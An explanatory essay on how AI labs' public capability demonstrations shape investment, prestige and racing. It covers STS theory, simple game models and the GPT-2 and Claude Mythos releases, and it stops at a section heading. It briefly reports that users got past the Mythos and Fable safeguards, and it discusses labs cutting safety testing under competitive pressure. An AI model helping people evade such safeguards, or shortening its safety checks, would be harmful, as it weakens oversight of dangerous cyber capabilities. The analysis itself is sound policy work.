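# How public capability demonstrations shape AI lab incentives and racing

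## What a capability demonstration is and what it does

A capability demonstration is an event or publication in which the developer of an AI system, or someone acting for the developer, shows the public something the system can do. Examples include matches against human champions, product launches, test scores and proofs of open conjectures in mathematics. The practice goes back at least to 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level known at the time, now release almost every new model with some kind of demonstration.

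One worry about these demonstrations is that they make labs race, which means speeding up development or release, or taking more risk, because a rival might get there first. In the simplest version, one lab shows a new ability, the others see it, and they all speed up. Whether that happens depends partly on what people learn from a demonstration and what they wanted from it. This is easiest to see in a case much smaller than a frontier model.

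### A demo before investors

In 2020 a start-up founder went on stage at a technology conference in Jerusalem to show that a Wi-Fi router could detect an old man's fall. A young actor, whom the founder introduced as an 80-year-old called John, sat down on a sofa, got up to go to the bathroom and fell over. One screen showed his position as a red dot, another labelled his movements, and on a third an app alerted his son and called an ambulance. The demonstration took three minutes and nine seconds. The sociologist Claude Rosental, who studies demonstrations, attended the conference and analysed the scene in *TECH | DEMO*, a journal issue edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023).

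Founders came to such a stage to find investors, partners and press coverage. The investors had to decide whether to put money in, but they learned little about the device from the demonstration. A prototype had recognised one fall by a healthy actor, and everyone on stage knew in advance when it would happen. The founder said that the router could tell a human from an animal, but the demonstration did not include an animal. The audience also could not see how often the system would call an ambulance for someone who had only sat down hard.

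Journalists needed pictures and a story about the future, and politicians at the conference liked to appear next to technical progress. The organiser, an investment platform with stakes in many start-ups, also wanted to show its own strength. More than 23,000 people had registered, including 470 venture capitalists, and the size of the crowd was part of the argument for trusting the platform.

A competitor in the audience would instead have learned that another firm had a prototype, a place to show it publicly, and the attention of people with money. It might hardly matter to that competitor whether the fall detector worked well. A demonstration can be weak evidence about a technology and still be good evidence about a rival's position, so a theory of racing has to distinguish between the two.

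### Kinds of AI demonstration

AI labs show what their systems can do in at least seven ways. The most important differences are who sets the conditions and who can check the result.

| Kind | Who sets the conditions | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Staged match: the system plays a person before an audience | The lab and the opponent agree the rules; the lab usually proposes the opponent, date and venue | Anyone can follow the moves; only the lab can examine how the system chose them |
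| Live demo: a presenter runs the system before an audience | The lab, down to the wording of the requests | The audience sees one run, including any failure; nobody can repeat it without access |
| Edited video | The lab, which also decides what to cut | Nobody outside the lab, until it gives access |
| Benchmark score: a result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | The benchmark's makers write the tasks; the lab often runs the test and picks the settings | Outsiders who have both the model and the questions |
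| Contest result: the system attempts problems from a human competition | The organisers write the problems; the lab decides whether to enter and how much computing power to use | Organisers or independent markers can check the answers, though seldom how the system reached them |
| Solved open problem | Researchers posed the problem, often decades earlier; the lab chooses which problems to try | Specialists or proof-checking software can check the solution; only the lab knows how many other problems defeated the system |
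| Restricted release: the lab gives a model only to vetted users and tells the public what it can do | The lab, which picks the users and may limit what they publish | The vetted users; everyone else relies on their word and on the system card, in which the lab reports capabilities, safety tests and known risks |

A result can be easy to check without revealing how it was produced. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, but the proof doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much a mathematician helped. Similarly, a benchmark score doesn't show whether the lab tried several settings and published only the best result. With an edited video, an outsider can't even confirm that the event happened as shown.

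Live events can fail in public in a way that videos can't, and audiences probably give them credit for taking that risk. Eckel and colleagues recall the 2019 launch of Tesla's Cybertruck, where a metal ball broke window glass that the company had presented as bullet-proof. But live events also involve a good deal of staging. The choice of task, setting, editing and audience shapes what a demonstration appears to prove. Marres and Sormani (2023) point out in *Testing ‘AI’* that at the 2016 match in Seoul between the Go program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol, the organisers hid a laptop under the table and kept the control room off the broadcast. Ordinary software demos are staged too, and presenters are often advised to bring a second machine in case the first crashes and to keep the customer's hands off the keyboard.

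### Witnesses

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), who examine how people make science and technology and come to accept them, have spent decades asking why an audience should make a claim more believable. The best-known answer comes from *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of the experiments Robert Boyle carried out in England around 1660. Boyle pumped the air out of a glass globe and watched what happened to the things inside. His critics could reasonably ask why anyone who had not been in the room should believe him.

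According to Shapin and Schaffer, Boyle's solution was to increase the number of witnesses. He and his colleagues performed trials in front of members of the Royal Society, some of whom signed a written record. He also described his air pump so that others could build one and repeat the trials. This second method worked badly because pumps were expensive and leaked, and people struggled to build one from the description alone. His third method, which reached far more people, was to write long, detailed reports with engravings and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could feel they had been present. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing.

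The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the Royal Society's meeting room was not a public place, because the members decided who came in. He also argued that people could see that something happened without knowing why, so no number of gentlemen looking at a leaky pump could settle what, if anything, was inside its globe.

Both objections apply to AI with little change. A witness to a demonstration is someone whose presence or later testimony makes it count as evidence, such as a defeated champion, a contest marker, or a security researcher with early access to a restricted model. The lab often chooses these witnesses. Nearly everyone else is a virtual witness who reads the lab's announcement and looks at its charts. A frontier model is also much harder to copy than an air pump, so a rival lab may be the only outsider with the means to attempt a replication. Rivals are therefore the best-qualified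 judges of a demonstration, though they also have the most to fear from it.

Witnesses are only part of what makes people believe claims about new technology. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly draws on Shapin's later work for a long list of factors, including the number and directness of testimonies and the reputation and manner of the person making the claim. Joly also distinguishes scientific claims, which concern research already done, from technological promises, which concern future work and can be tested in advance in few ways. A demonstration combines the two, because people use what a system did today to judge what its makers will achieve in two years, and no witness can vouch for that inference.

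### Experiments and displays

*Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), by the sociologist Harry Collins, draws a second distinction, between experiments and displays. The outcome of an experiment is open, and specialists may argue for years about what it means. The people running a display already know, or think they know, what will happen, and have practised until they can produce it. Problems arise when an audience mistakes a display for an experiment.

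Collins's main example is a train crash. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a locomotive at about 100 miles an hour into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of invited guests and television cameras. The flask survived. The board presented this as proof that transporting nuclear waste was safe, and it looked like proof to viewers at home. But the board's engineers already had good reason to expect the result from calculations and trials with models. Engineers on the side of the environmental group Greenpeace objected that the choice of flask and locomotive had made survival more likely. Viewers seemed to have more reason to feel certain than the specialists, despite knowing less, because they saw the flask hold and couldn't judge whether a different flask, hit in a different way, would have held too.

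The same year, American aviation authorities crashed an unmanned airliner in the Californian desert to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball, but the crash produced one anyway. The argument continued because the aircraft had come down in the wrong position, and the additive's supporters could say that it had never had a fair trial. A failed demonstration is therefore not automatically a clean experiment.

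AI demonstrations range from displays to experiments, and where one falls often depends on a decision about publication that the audience never hears about. The scripted part of a product launch is a display. A contest entry is close to an experiment if the lab commits beforehand to publishing the score, good or bad. If the lab waits for the score and announces it only when it is flattering, the public sees something much more like a display, even though the outcome of the test was uncertain. The same is true of a benchmark that the lab has run privately many times before the launch.

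### What people use demos for

Rehearsing a demonstration takes work that someone has to fund. The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which relied heavily on corporate sponsors, organized much of its work around such rehearsal. *Demo or Die* (Lunenfeld, 1998) quotes the lab's founding director, Nicholas Negroponte, who told his researchers to forget technical papers and "prove by doing". The lab replaced the academic slogan "publish or perish" with "demo or die", which people often credit to Negroponte, though Eckel and colleagues say he did not coin it. Sponsors visited to see whether they were getting their money's worth, and researchers from other places came to see who was ahead.

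Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l’aide de démos*, analysed how two demos came about, one at the Media Lab and the other at a Silicon Valley software firm. In both, the demonstrators used what he calls techno-rhetoric, a coordinated mixture of words, gestures and handling of the device. Their methods fell somewhere between those of a play, an advertisement and a film trailer. Rosental stresses how much organisation and shared effort went into these short performances, and hence how demanding it is to make a technological promise. A team does this work before anyone outside has agreed to believe the promise.

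His Jerusalem study describes how a founder demonstrated a router. The founder explained briefly how it worked, using a few sketches, and skipped the details as "a little bit too techy". He then showed a very small selection of its functions and told a story about John, a person in need. He said more than once that the device respected privacy because it had no camera. A few minutes later, he suggested that it could count the people in front of a television, and perhaps analyse their gestures, for advertisers. A demo like this can mislead even if nobody lies. The story drew attention to one use of the technology, and a listener who thought only about John would not think much about the advertisers.

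Besides persuading people, the demos Rosental studied gave them a chance to meet and to exchange contacts, information and ideas while a device was running or just afterwards. The conference organisers had also arranged over a thousand one-to-one meetings in advance. When the pandemic prevented a gathering in 2021, they decided not to hold the event online, citing hands-on demos as one reason. Rosental's book *The Demonstration Society* (2021) covers everything from street protests to product launches, and across his work he treats demos as tools for winning funds and managing projects as well as for convincing people. When the parts must work together in front of visitors on a set date, managers and funders can see how far the project has really got.

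This is ethnography, a close description of a few settings. It is good evidence that investors, founders and managers use demos in these ways, but it does not show how much more money a firm raises because it gave one.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The promise that a demo supports may later bind the people who made it. The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how this happens in a series of studies in the 1990s and called it the promise-requirement cycle. One of their cases is membrane technology. A membrane here is a thin film that lets some substances through and blocks others. Engineers had used such films for separate purposes, such as taking salt out of seawater or cleaning the blood of patients with kidney disease.

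The cycle starts when somebody makes a promise. In this case, researchers and industrialists began to speak of "membrane technology", which then existed mostly in name, as a single field with a large future. They promised that films would replace older, more wasteful ways of separating substances.

Next, other people accept the promise as a reason to act. Researchers can cite it in grant applications, and companies and ministries put it on their agendas. The Dutch government, for example, set up a membrane research programme in the 1980s.

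Once a programme is funded, the hope behind it becomes a set of requirements. The programme needs goals, so its members have to decide what a good membrane must do, such as how much liquid it should pass and how long it should last. People who fall short of these goals are expected to explain why. Firms that doubt the promise may still feel they should take part, in case their competitors turn out to be right.

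Then the work produces results, meetings and specialists whose careers depend on the field, and these lead to new promises. Van Lente treated the rise of membranes as the growth of a social world around a technology that was still only a possibility. He found something similar on a smaller scale at the Dutch chemical company Akzo, where expectations protected one research project and shaped its agenda.

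Nobody in this process has to be fully convinced, as long as each participant expects the others to act on the promise. Van Lente therefore compares statements about future technology to commands. Once people accept something as a promise, they feel they must act on it. Joly adds that promoters of a technology often create urgency by arguing that there will be room only for the winners and none for latecomers. They may also present progress as a law of nature, as people do with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If enough people act on such a forecast, they can make it come true, partly because the alternatives don't get the early support they need.

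An AI demonstration could feed the cycle if a lab shows a new ability and implies that its next model will do more. Investors would fund that model, the lab would have a target it would be embarrassed to miss, and its rivals would adopt the same target. The membrane case is limited evidence for this argument because it concerns the slow formation of a publicly funded research field, with no single spectacular event at the start. It also includes no measure of whether competition made anyone work faster or take more risks. The cycle can also lose momentum. After gene therapy disappointed its backers, Joly notes, scholars and the US Food and Drug Administration looked more critically at the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

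### Persuasion, fundraising and prestige

People who arrange demonstrations usually have several aims, three of which are relevant to racing. Persuasion means changing what an audience believes about the system. Fundraising means using the demonstration to get resources from investors, sponsors, customers or governments. Prestige is how highly researchers, potential recruits, the press and officials regard the organizers compared with others.

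A demo can influence how people see the whole field as well as the system shown. Newell, in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, lists education among the purposes of a demo and remarks that some visitors, particularly executives, may get almost all their basic knowledge of the field from demos. Presenters differ widely in standing. Cornfeld (2017), in *Stages of Technology*, examines demos by chief executives unveiling products in keynote addresses and by founders of new start-ups pitching in funding competitions.

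Start-up accelerators, programmes that train groups of young companies for a few months, end with a "demo day" on which the founders present to possible investors. *Preparing for Demo Day at a Startup Accelerator* (Rosental, 2024) studies this ritual. Founders can raise money without much persuasion, because an investor who has doubts about a product may still buy a share in the firm if he expects other investors to want one next year.

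Prestige is different because it depends on rank. Two labs can both convince the public that their models write good software, and both can raise money, but only one can be the first to solve a famous problem. Prestige also does not always go to the people who did the technical work. The organiser in Jerusalem gained standing from devices it had not built.

A capability demonstration can give a rival lab different reasons to react. A lab that learns something is possible may change its research plans, and one that sees investors moving towards a competitor may worry about its next funding round. A lab that has only lost prestige might respond with its own demonstration without changing the pace of its research.

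## The view that demonstrations push labs to race

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, argues that when one lab announces a breakthrough, its competitors come under pressure to release something quickly and often cut short their planned safety evaluations. On this view, demonstrations are a cause of racing, and much of their effect comes from influencing people outside the labs.

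### From a showing to a shorter test

On this view, the pressure to race begins with expectations. Investors, recruits, customers and officials have only a rough idea of what the best AI system can do until a demonstration gives them a specific example. They then start to expect the same from other labs. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, describe product launches as strategic spectacles that let the public play with a new technology. They suspect that the big AI firms could not afford the computing power to train their models without the attention and hype.

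Officials react to demonstrations too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", as saying that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

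Outsiders then judge other labs by the new example. A lab whose model seemed good last week has to explain why the same model can't do what a rival's just did. Benchmark scores make the comparison quick. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, anyone could see that it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a widely used index of model ability.

The rival now has to decide what to release in response and when. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 and retook the top of the leaderboard, and Google also introduced new models. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so at most Kimi K3 changed when the American labs released models they had already built. Some commentators think these labs keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public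 evidence confirms it.

Once a lab has a launch date, slower work has to fit around it. Safety testing is an obvious candidate for cuts because outsiders can hardly see it. Journalists and investors notice a missed launch at once, but they may never find out that a lab tested for two weeks instead of six. Much of the testing also needs a finished model, so it comes last, after earlier delays have used up any spare time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A race would leave less time for that research and draw people and money away from it. It would probably also make developers more secretive, which would make the damage harder for others to notice.

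A demonstration's effect on expectations might wear off. McKelvey and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that AI systems are "impressive but not robust" and that they amaze people in the first demo but show their weaknesses after a hundred uses. But a rival that waits for users to discover those weaknesses may lose customers in the meantime, so it can reasonably decide to hurry even if it suspects that the demonstration made the system look better than it is.

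### Why rank makes it worse

Money alone might not produce a race, because a demonstration that persuades investors AI is worth more than they thought could lead them to put more into every lab. Prestige, however, depends on rank, so a lab can improve its model a great deal and still lose prestige if a rival improves more.

Labs and the people who watch them seem to care about rank. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), describes the labs as racing for talent, for the best models, or simply for the models that score best on tests. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, partly because this could speed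 up the labs' own work. Participants also named pressures to release them, including "a culture of boasting about capabilities". If they are right, labs sometimes show things they would hide if they considered only their commercial interests.

Competition for rank is also wasteful. If two labs each cut a month of testing to get ahead of the other, they may finish in the same order as before, but with less-tested models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this kind of contest mathematically. In the model, what the paper calls the takeoff period lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months when they all follow a common rule, and the contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference. The prize includes more than prestige, though, and the strength of the contest is an assumption, set so that racing labs put half their computing power into research.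 These figures therefore illustrate the argument but don't test it.

### A game between two labs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard account of why sensible companies might race. Responsible development here means testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it if the risks are too high. This takes time and money. The delay hurts a company most when being first is valuable, because the first company can win customers who find it troublesome to switch and can hire scarce researchers before others do.

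If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected position improves and its competitors' positions get worse, so they have a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by not taking care.

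A small game shows how this applies to demonstrations. Two labs, A and B, have each built a new model. Each can show it now or test it for longer, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters for the first result. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B tests longer | B shows now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
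| A shows now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by showing, whatever Lab B does. If B tests, A gets 4 by showing and 3 by testing. If B shows, A gets 2 by showing and 1 by testing. B is in the same position, so both labs show now and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs can reach this outcome even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

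Now suppose the public punishes botched demos, so a lab that shows first gets only 2.5 on average. For example, rushed demos might fail half the time, and a failure might leave the lab with 1 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same. If B tests, A now does better by testing too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B shows, A still does better by showing, since 2 is more than 1. It is therefore stable for both labs to test or for both to show, since neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This second game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to go after a hare.

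A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and showing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Testing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so even after the change, A needs to be fairly confident that B will test before it chooses to test itself. In the original game, showing was worth exactly one point more than testing whatever the value of *p*, so no amount of confidence in B would have made testing the better choice.

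The example leaves the payoff at 2 when both labs show, which would make sense if the public were more forgiving when both labs rushed. If punishment for botched demos pushed that payoff below 1 as well, each lab would do best to test whatever the other did, and the problem would disappear. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they benefit from reaching the market early. Regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex system is.

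*To regulate or not* (2019) models the same tension as a race with many steps. Developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and move at a normal speed. Those who ignore the procedures save those resources and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Whether ignoring the procedures is the better choice depends on how likely the disaster is and how valuable the extra speed is.

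This view assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be, since a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they cite work that finds late movers often do better. They also warn that a single-round game is likely to make the problem look worse than it is. Real labs interact repeatedly, so a lab can build trust by waiting and can expect retaliation if it doesn't. On the other hand, close competitors have more to gain from getting ahead, as an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, and leaderboards make it easy to see how close labs are.

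All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and a lab has an interest in blaming haste on competition rather than on its own choices. That doesn't affect the logic of the game, but the claim that it describes real labs needs evidence from other sources.

### How talk of a race can start one

If the two-thirds threshold is at all realistic, a lab may start racing just because its beliefs about its rivals have changed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a risk separate from those of an actual race, though they thought the talk partly reflected real changes, such as competition between companies for a limited number of skilled researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

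Abel's *AAAI 2018 Notes* (2018), an attendee's record of their conference presentation, lists three groups of dangers. Merely talking about a race can crowd out wider debate and start an actual race. A race in progress encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. If someone wins, power may be concentrated in a few hands and open to abuse. The speakers proposed talking instead about AI as a shared good and about cooperation on safety-critical systems. If many people share the benefits, it matters less who wins. In the game, this means bringing the payoffs of 4 and 1 closer together.

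*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) similarly argues that developers who think they are in a race may feel obliged to cut corners whether or not the race is real. The Transformer article calls the story of a race between the United States and China a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, but this isn't independent support because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper it draws on. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do so, and not a prisoner's dilemma.

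Demonstrations matter here because labs can't watch each other test. When a lab sees a rival's demonstration, it may conclude that the rival isn't waiting. One early launch could push *p* below the threshold even if the rival had finished its tests.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people react this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

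The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In an analysis of 338 participants, people were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after the opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though the statistical support for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

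These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. The players were individuals in a simple game, not companies with safety teams, lawyers and a reputation to protect. They also knew what their opponent had chosen, whereas a lab has to infer a rival's choice from a demonstration the rival designed to impress.

### Four predictions

If demonstrations push labs to race, a lab should raise more money, or raise it on better terms, than it would have without the demonstration. Funding that arrives soon after a demonstration isn't enough to show this, because a lab that plans to raise money has good reason to schedule a demonstration just before.

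If demonstrations push labs to race, labs should launch earlier than planned after a competitor's demonstration, as many people believe Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Such a change of date would be the clearest evidence for this view. Two launches in the same week are much weaker evidence, since both labs may have fixed their dates months earlier.

On this view, labs would shift their research towards results that look impressive in public, moving people and computing power to famous problems and popular benchmarks and away from equally useful work that is hard to show. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, complained of a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and their field, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

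Finally, the view predicts that labs would cut testing when a rival's demonstration makes them hurry, by shortening evaluations, skipping some, or releasing a model before acting on the results. This prediction matters most for safety, but it could be false even if the other three are true, because a lab in a hurry might hire more testers, start testing earlier, or cut time from other work instead.

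## The view that demonstrations inform outsiders and can slow the race

A lab that stopped showing its models in public might still train the same systems for its own use, and everyone else would know less about what was coming. For this reason, some people inside and outside the labs regard capability demonstrations as a public service. They think demonstrations give outsiders time to prepare, reveal a system's faults early, and can build support for slowing down.

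### Three arguments for showing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gives the argument about preparation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that for several years, people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, and few policymakers thought it needed much regulation. He adds that even willing governments would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at breaking into software, changed this by making one danger concrete. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare for that model.

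The argument about faults supports gradual release. A lab first releases a weaker version of a system, users and researchers find problems the lab missed, and the lab applies what it learned before releasing a stronger version. OpenAI made this case in 2019. Gradual release works this way only if the faults of a weak model resemble those of a strong one, and Amodei doubts that they always do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more informative, but they can also do more damage.

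The most ambitious argument is that demonstrations could encourage restraint. A frightening demonstration could give labs some of the confidence in each other that the stag hunt requires, because each lab would know that the others were frightened too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier labs. He wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who does not work for a lab, endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and said it raised his hopes that humanity would survive AI.

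People who think demonstrations speed up the race expect them to lower labs' confidence in each other. Whether this happens may depend on what the lab does with the model afterwards. If a lab shows a dangerous ability but withholds the model, competitors might infer that it is waiting, which they can't infer from a product launch.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried this in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt for a page or more. The published samples were striking, but OpenAI had picked them by hand. OpenAI said that a good sample took a few tries, and that about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit.

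OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, its training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model less than a tenth the size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the full model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications.

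In May OpenAI began what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could assess each before the next. It made a version with 345 million parameters public and gave the larger ones to partners who were studying their risks. One partner, a group at the University of Texas at Austin, examined whether statistical methods could detect the model's writing. In August OpenAI released a version half the size of the full model and said that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plans for the full one. It released the full model in November.

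Many machine-learning researchers thought the original announcement was an attempt to create hype, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They also complained that they couldn't reproduce the work to check it. According to a blog post from that week, Anima Anandkumar, a prominent researcher, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. In the online magazine The Gradient, the essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. People in AI policy mostly approved because they thought the field needed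 to practise handling risky research, even if this model wasn't especially risky.

Part of the anger arose because OpenAI had broken a norm. AI researchers treat the open sharing of models and code as routine, according to Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews with them. CSET reports that the breach drew more attention than the model's writing did. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

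The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers material to study and started a debate about what labs should publish. There is less evidence that it restrained anyone. Several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, said he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. That is an example of restraint, but it involved one person and private conversations. When OpenAI decided to publish the 345-million version, it took into account that many others could already train a similar model. Holding a model back is therefore useful only while a lab has a lead, and the whole staged release of GPT-2 took nine months.

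### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei and Jack Clark, who both helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The company said it had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in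 Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Developers had fixed these flaws before the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once the company publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A lab can use this method to commit itself to a claim without helping attackers, but outsiders can't judge whether the claim is true until the lab publishes the document.

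Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned. Google was also a partner, so at least one company that trains competing models could try Mythos Preview.

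Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. According to mythos.one, a site of notes on the models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some areas for trusted partners.

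The restrictions continued with later versions. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the same site, describes several ways to get access to Mythos 5.1, including one for vetted cyberdefenders and another for life scientists through a programme run with the US government. In September only American organisations had access. In October Anthropic reorganised its access programme for security professionals into three tiers, with the level of access depending on the kind of work.

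The split relies on safeguards to give the public most of a model's usefulness while keeping its most dangerous abilities from people the lab hasn't vetted. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after users reportedly got past the safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Supporters of gradual release can argue that use exposed a fault, as it should. But the stakes were already high enough for a government to intervene, which gradual release is meant to avoid.

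### The White House vetting plan

According to the same news report, concern about Mythos triggered the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that his administration had previously taken a hands-off approach to AI development, and that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

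The law firm Taft summarises the order in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials must develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also set up a voluntary scheme under which a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order expressly does not create a compulsory licence.

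The White House finished the framework at the start of August and presented it to technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy as saying it would cover the most advanced American models and exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

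In this case, a demonstration does seem to have prompted a government to act within two months. The resulting restraint was modest. Vetting is voluntary and might delay a release by a few weeks, but it doesn't limit how fast a lab trains its next model. On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the terms amounted to telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

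Fear can also be a reason to speed up AI development. Anthropic argued in its announcement of Mythos Preview that the model's abilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A government that accepts this argument might insist on more testing while helping its own labs move faster.

### Whether the warning is an advertisement

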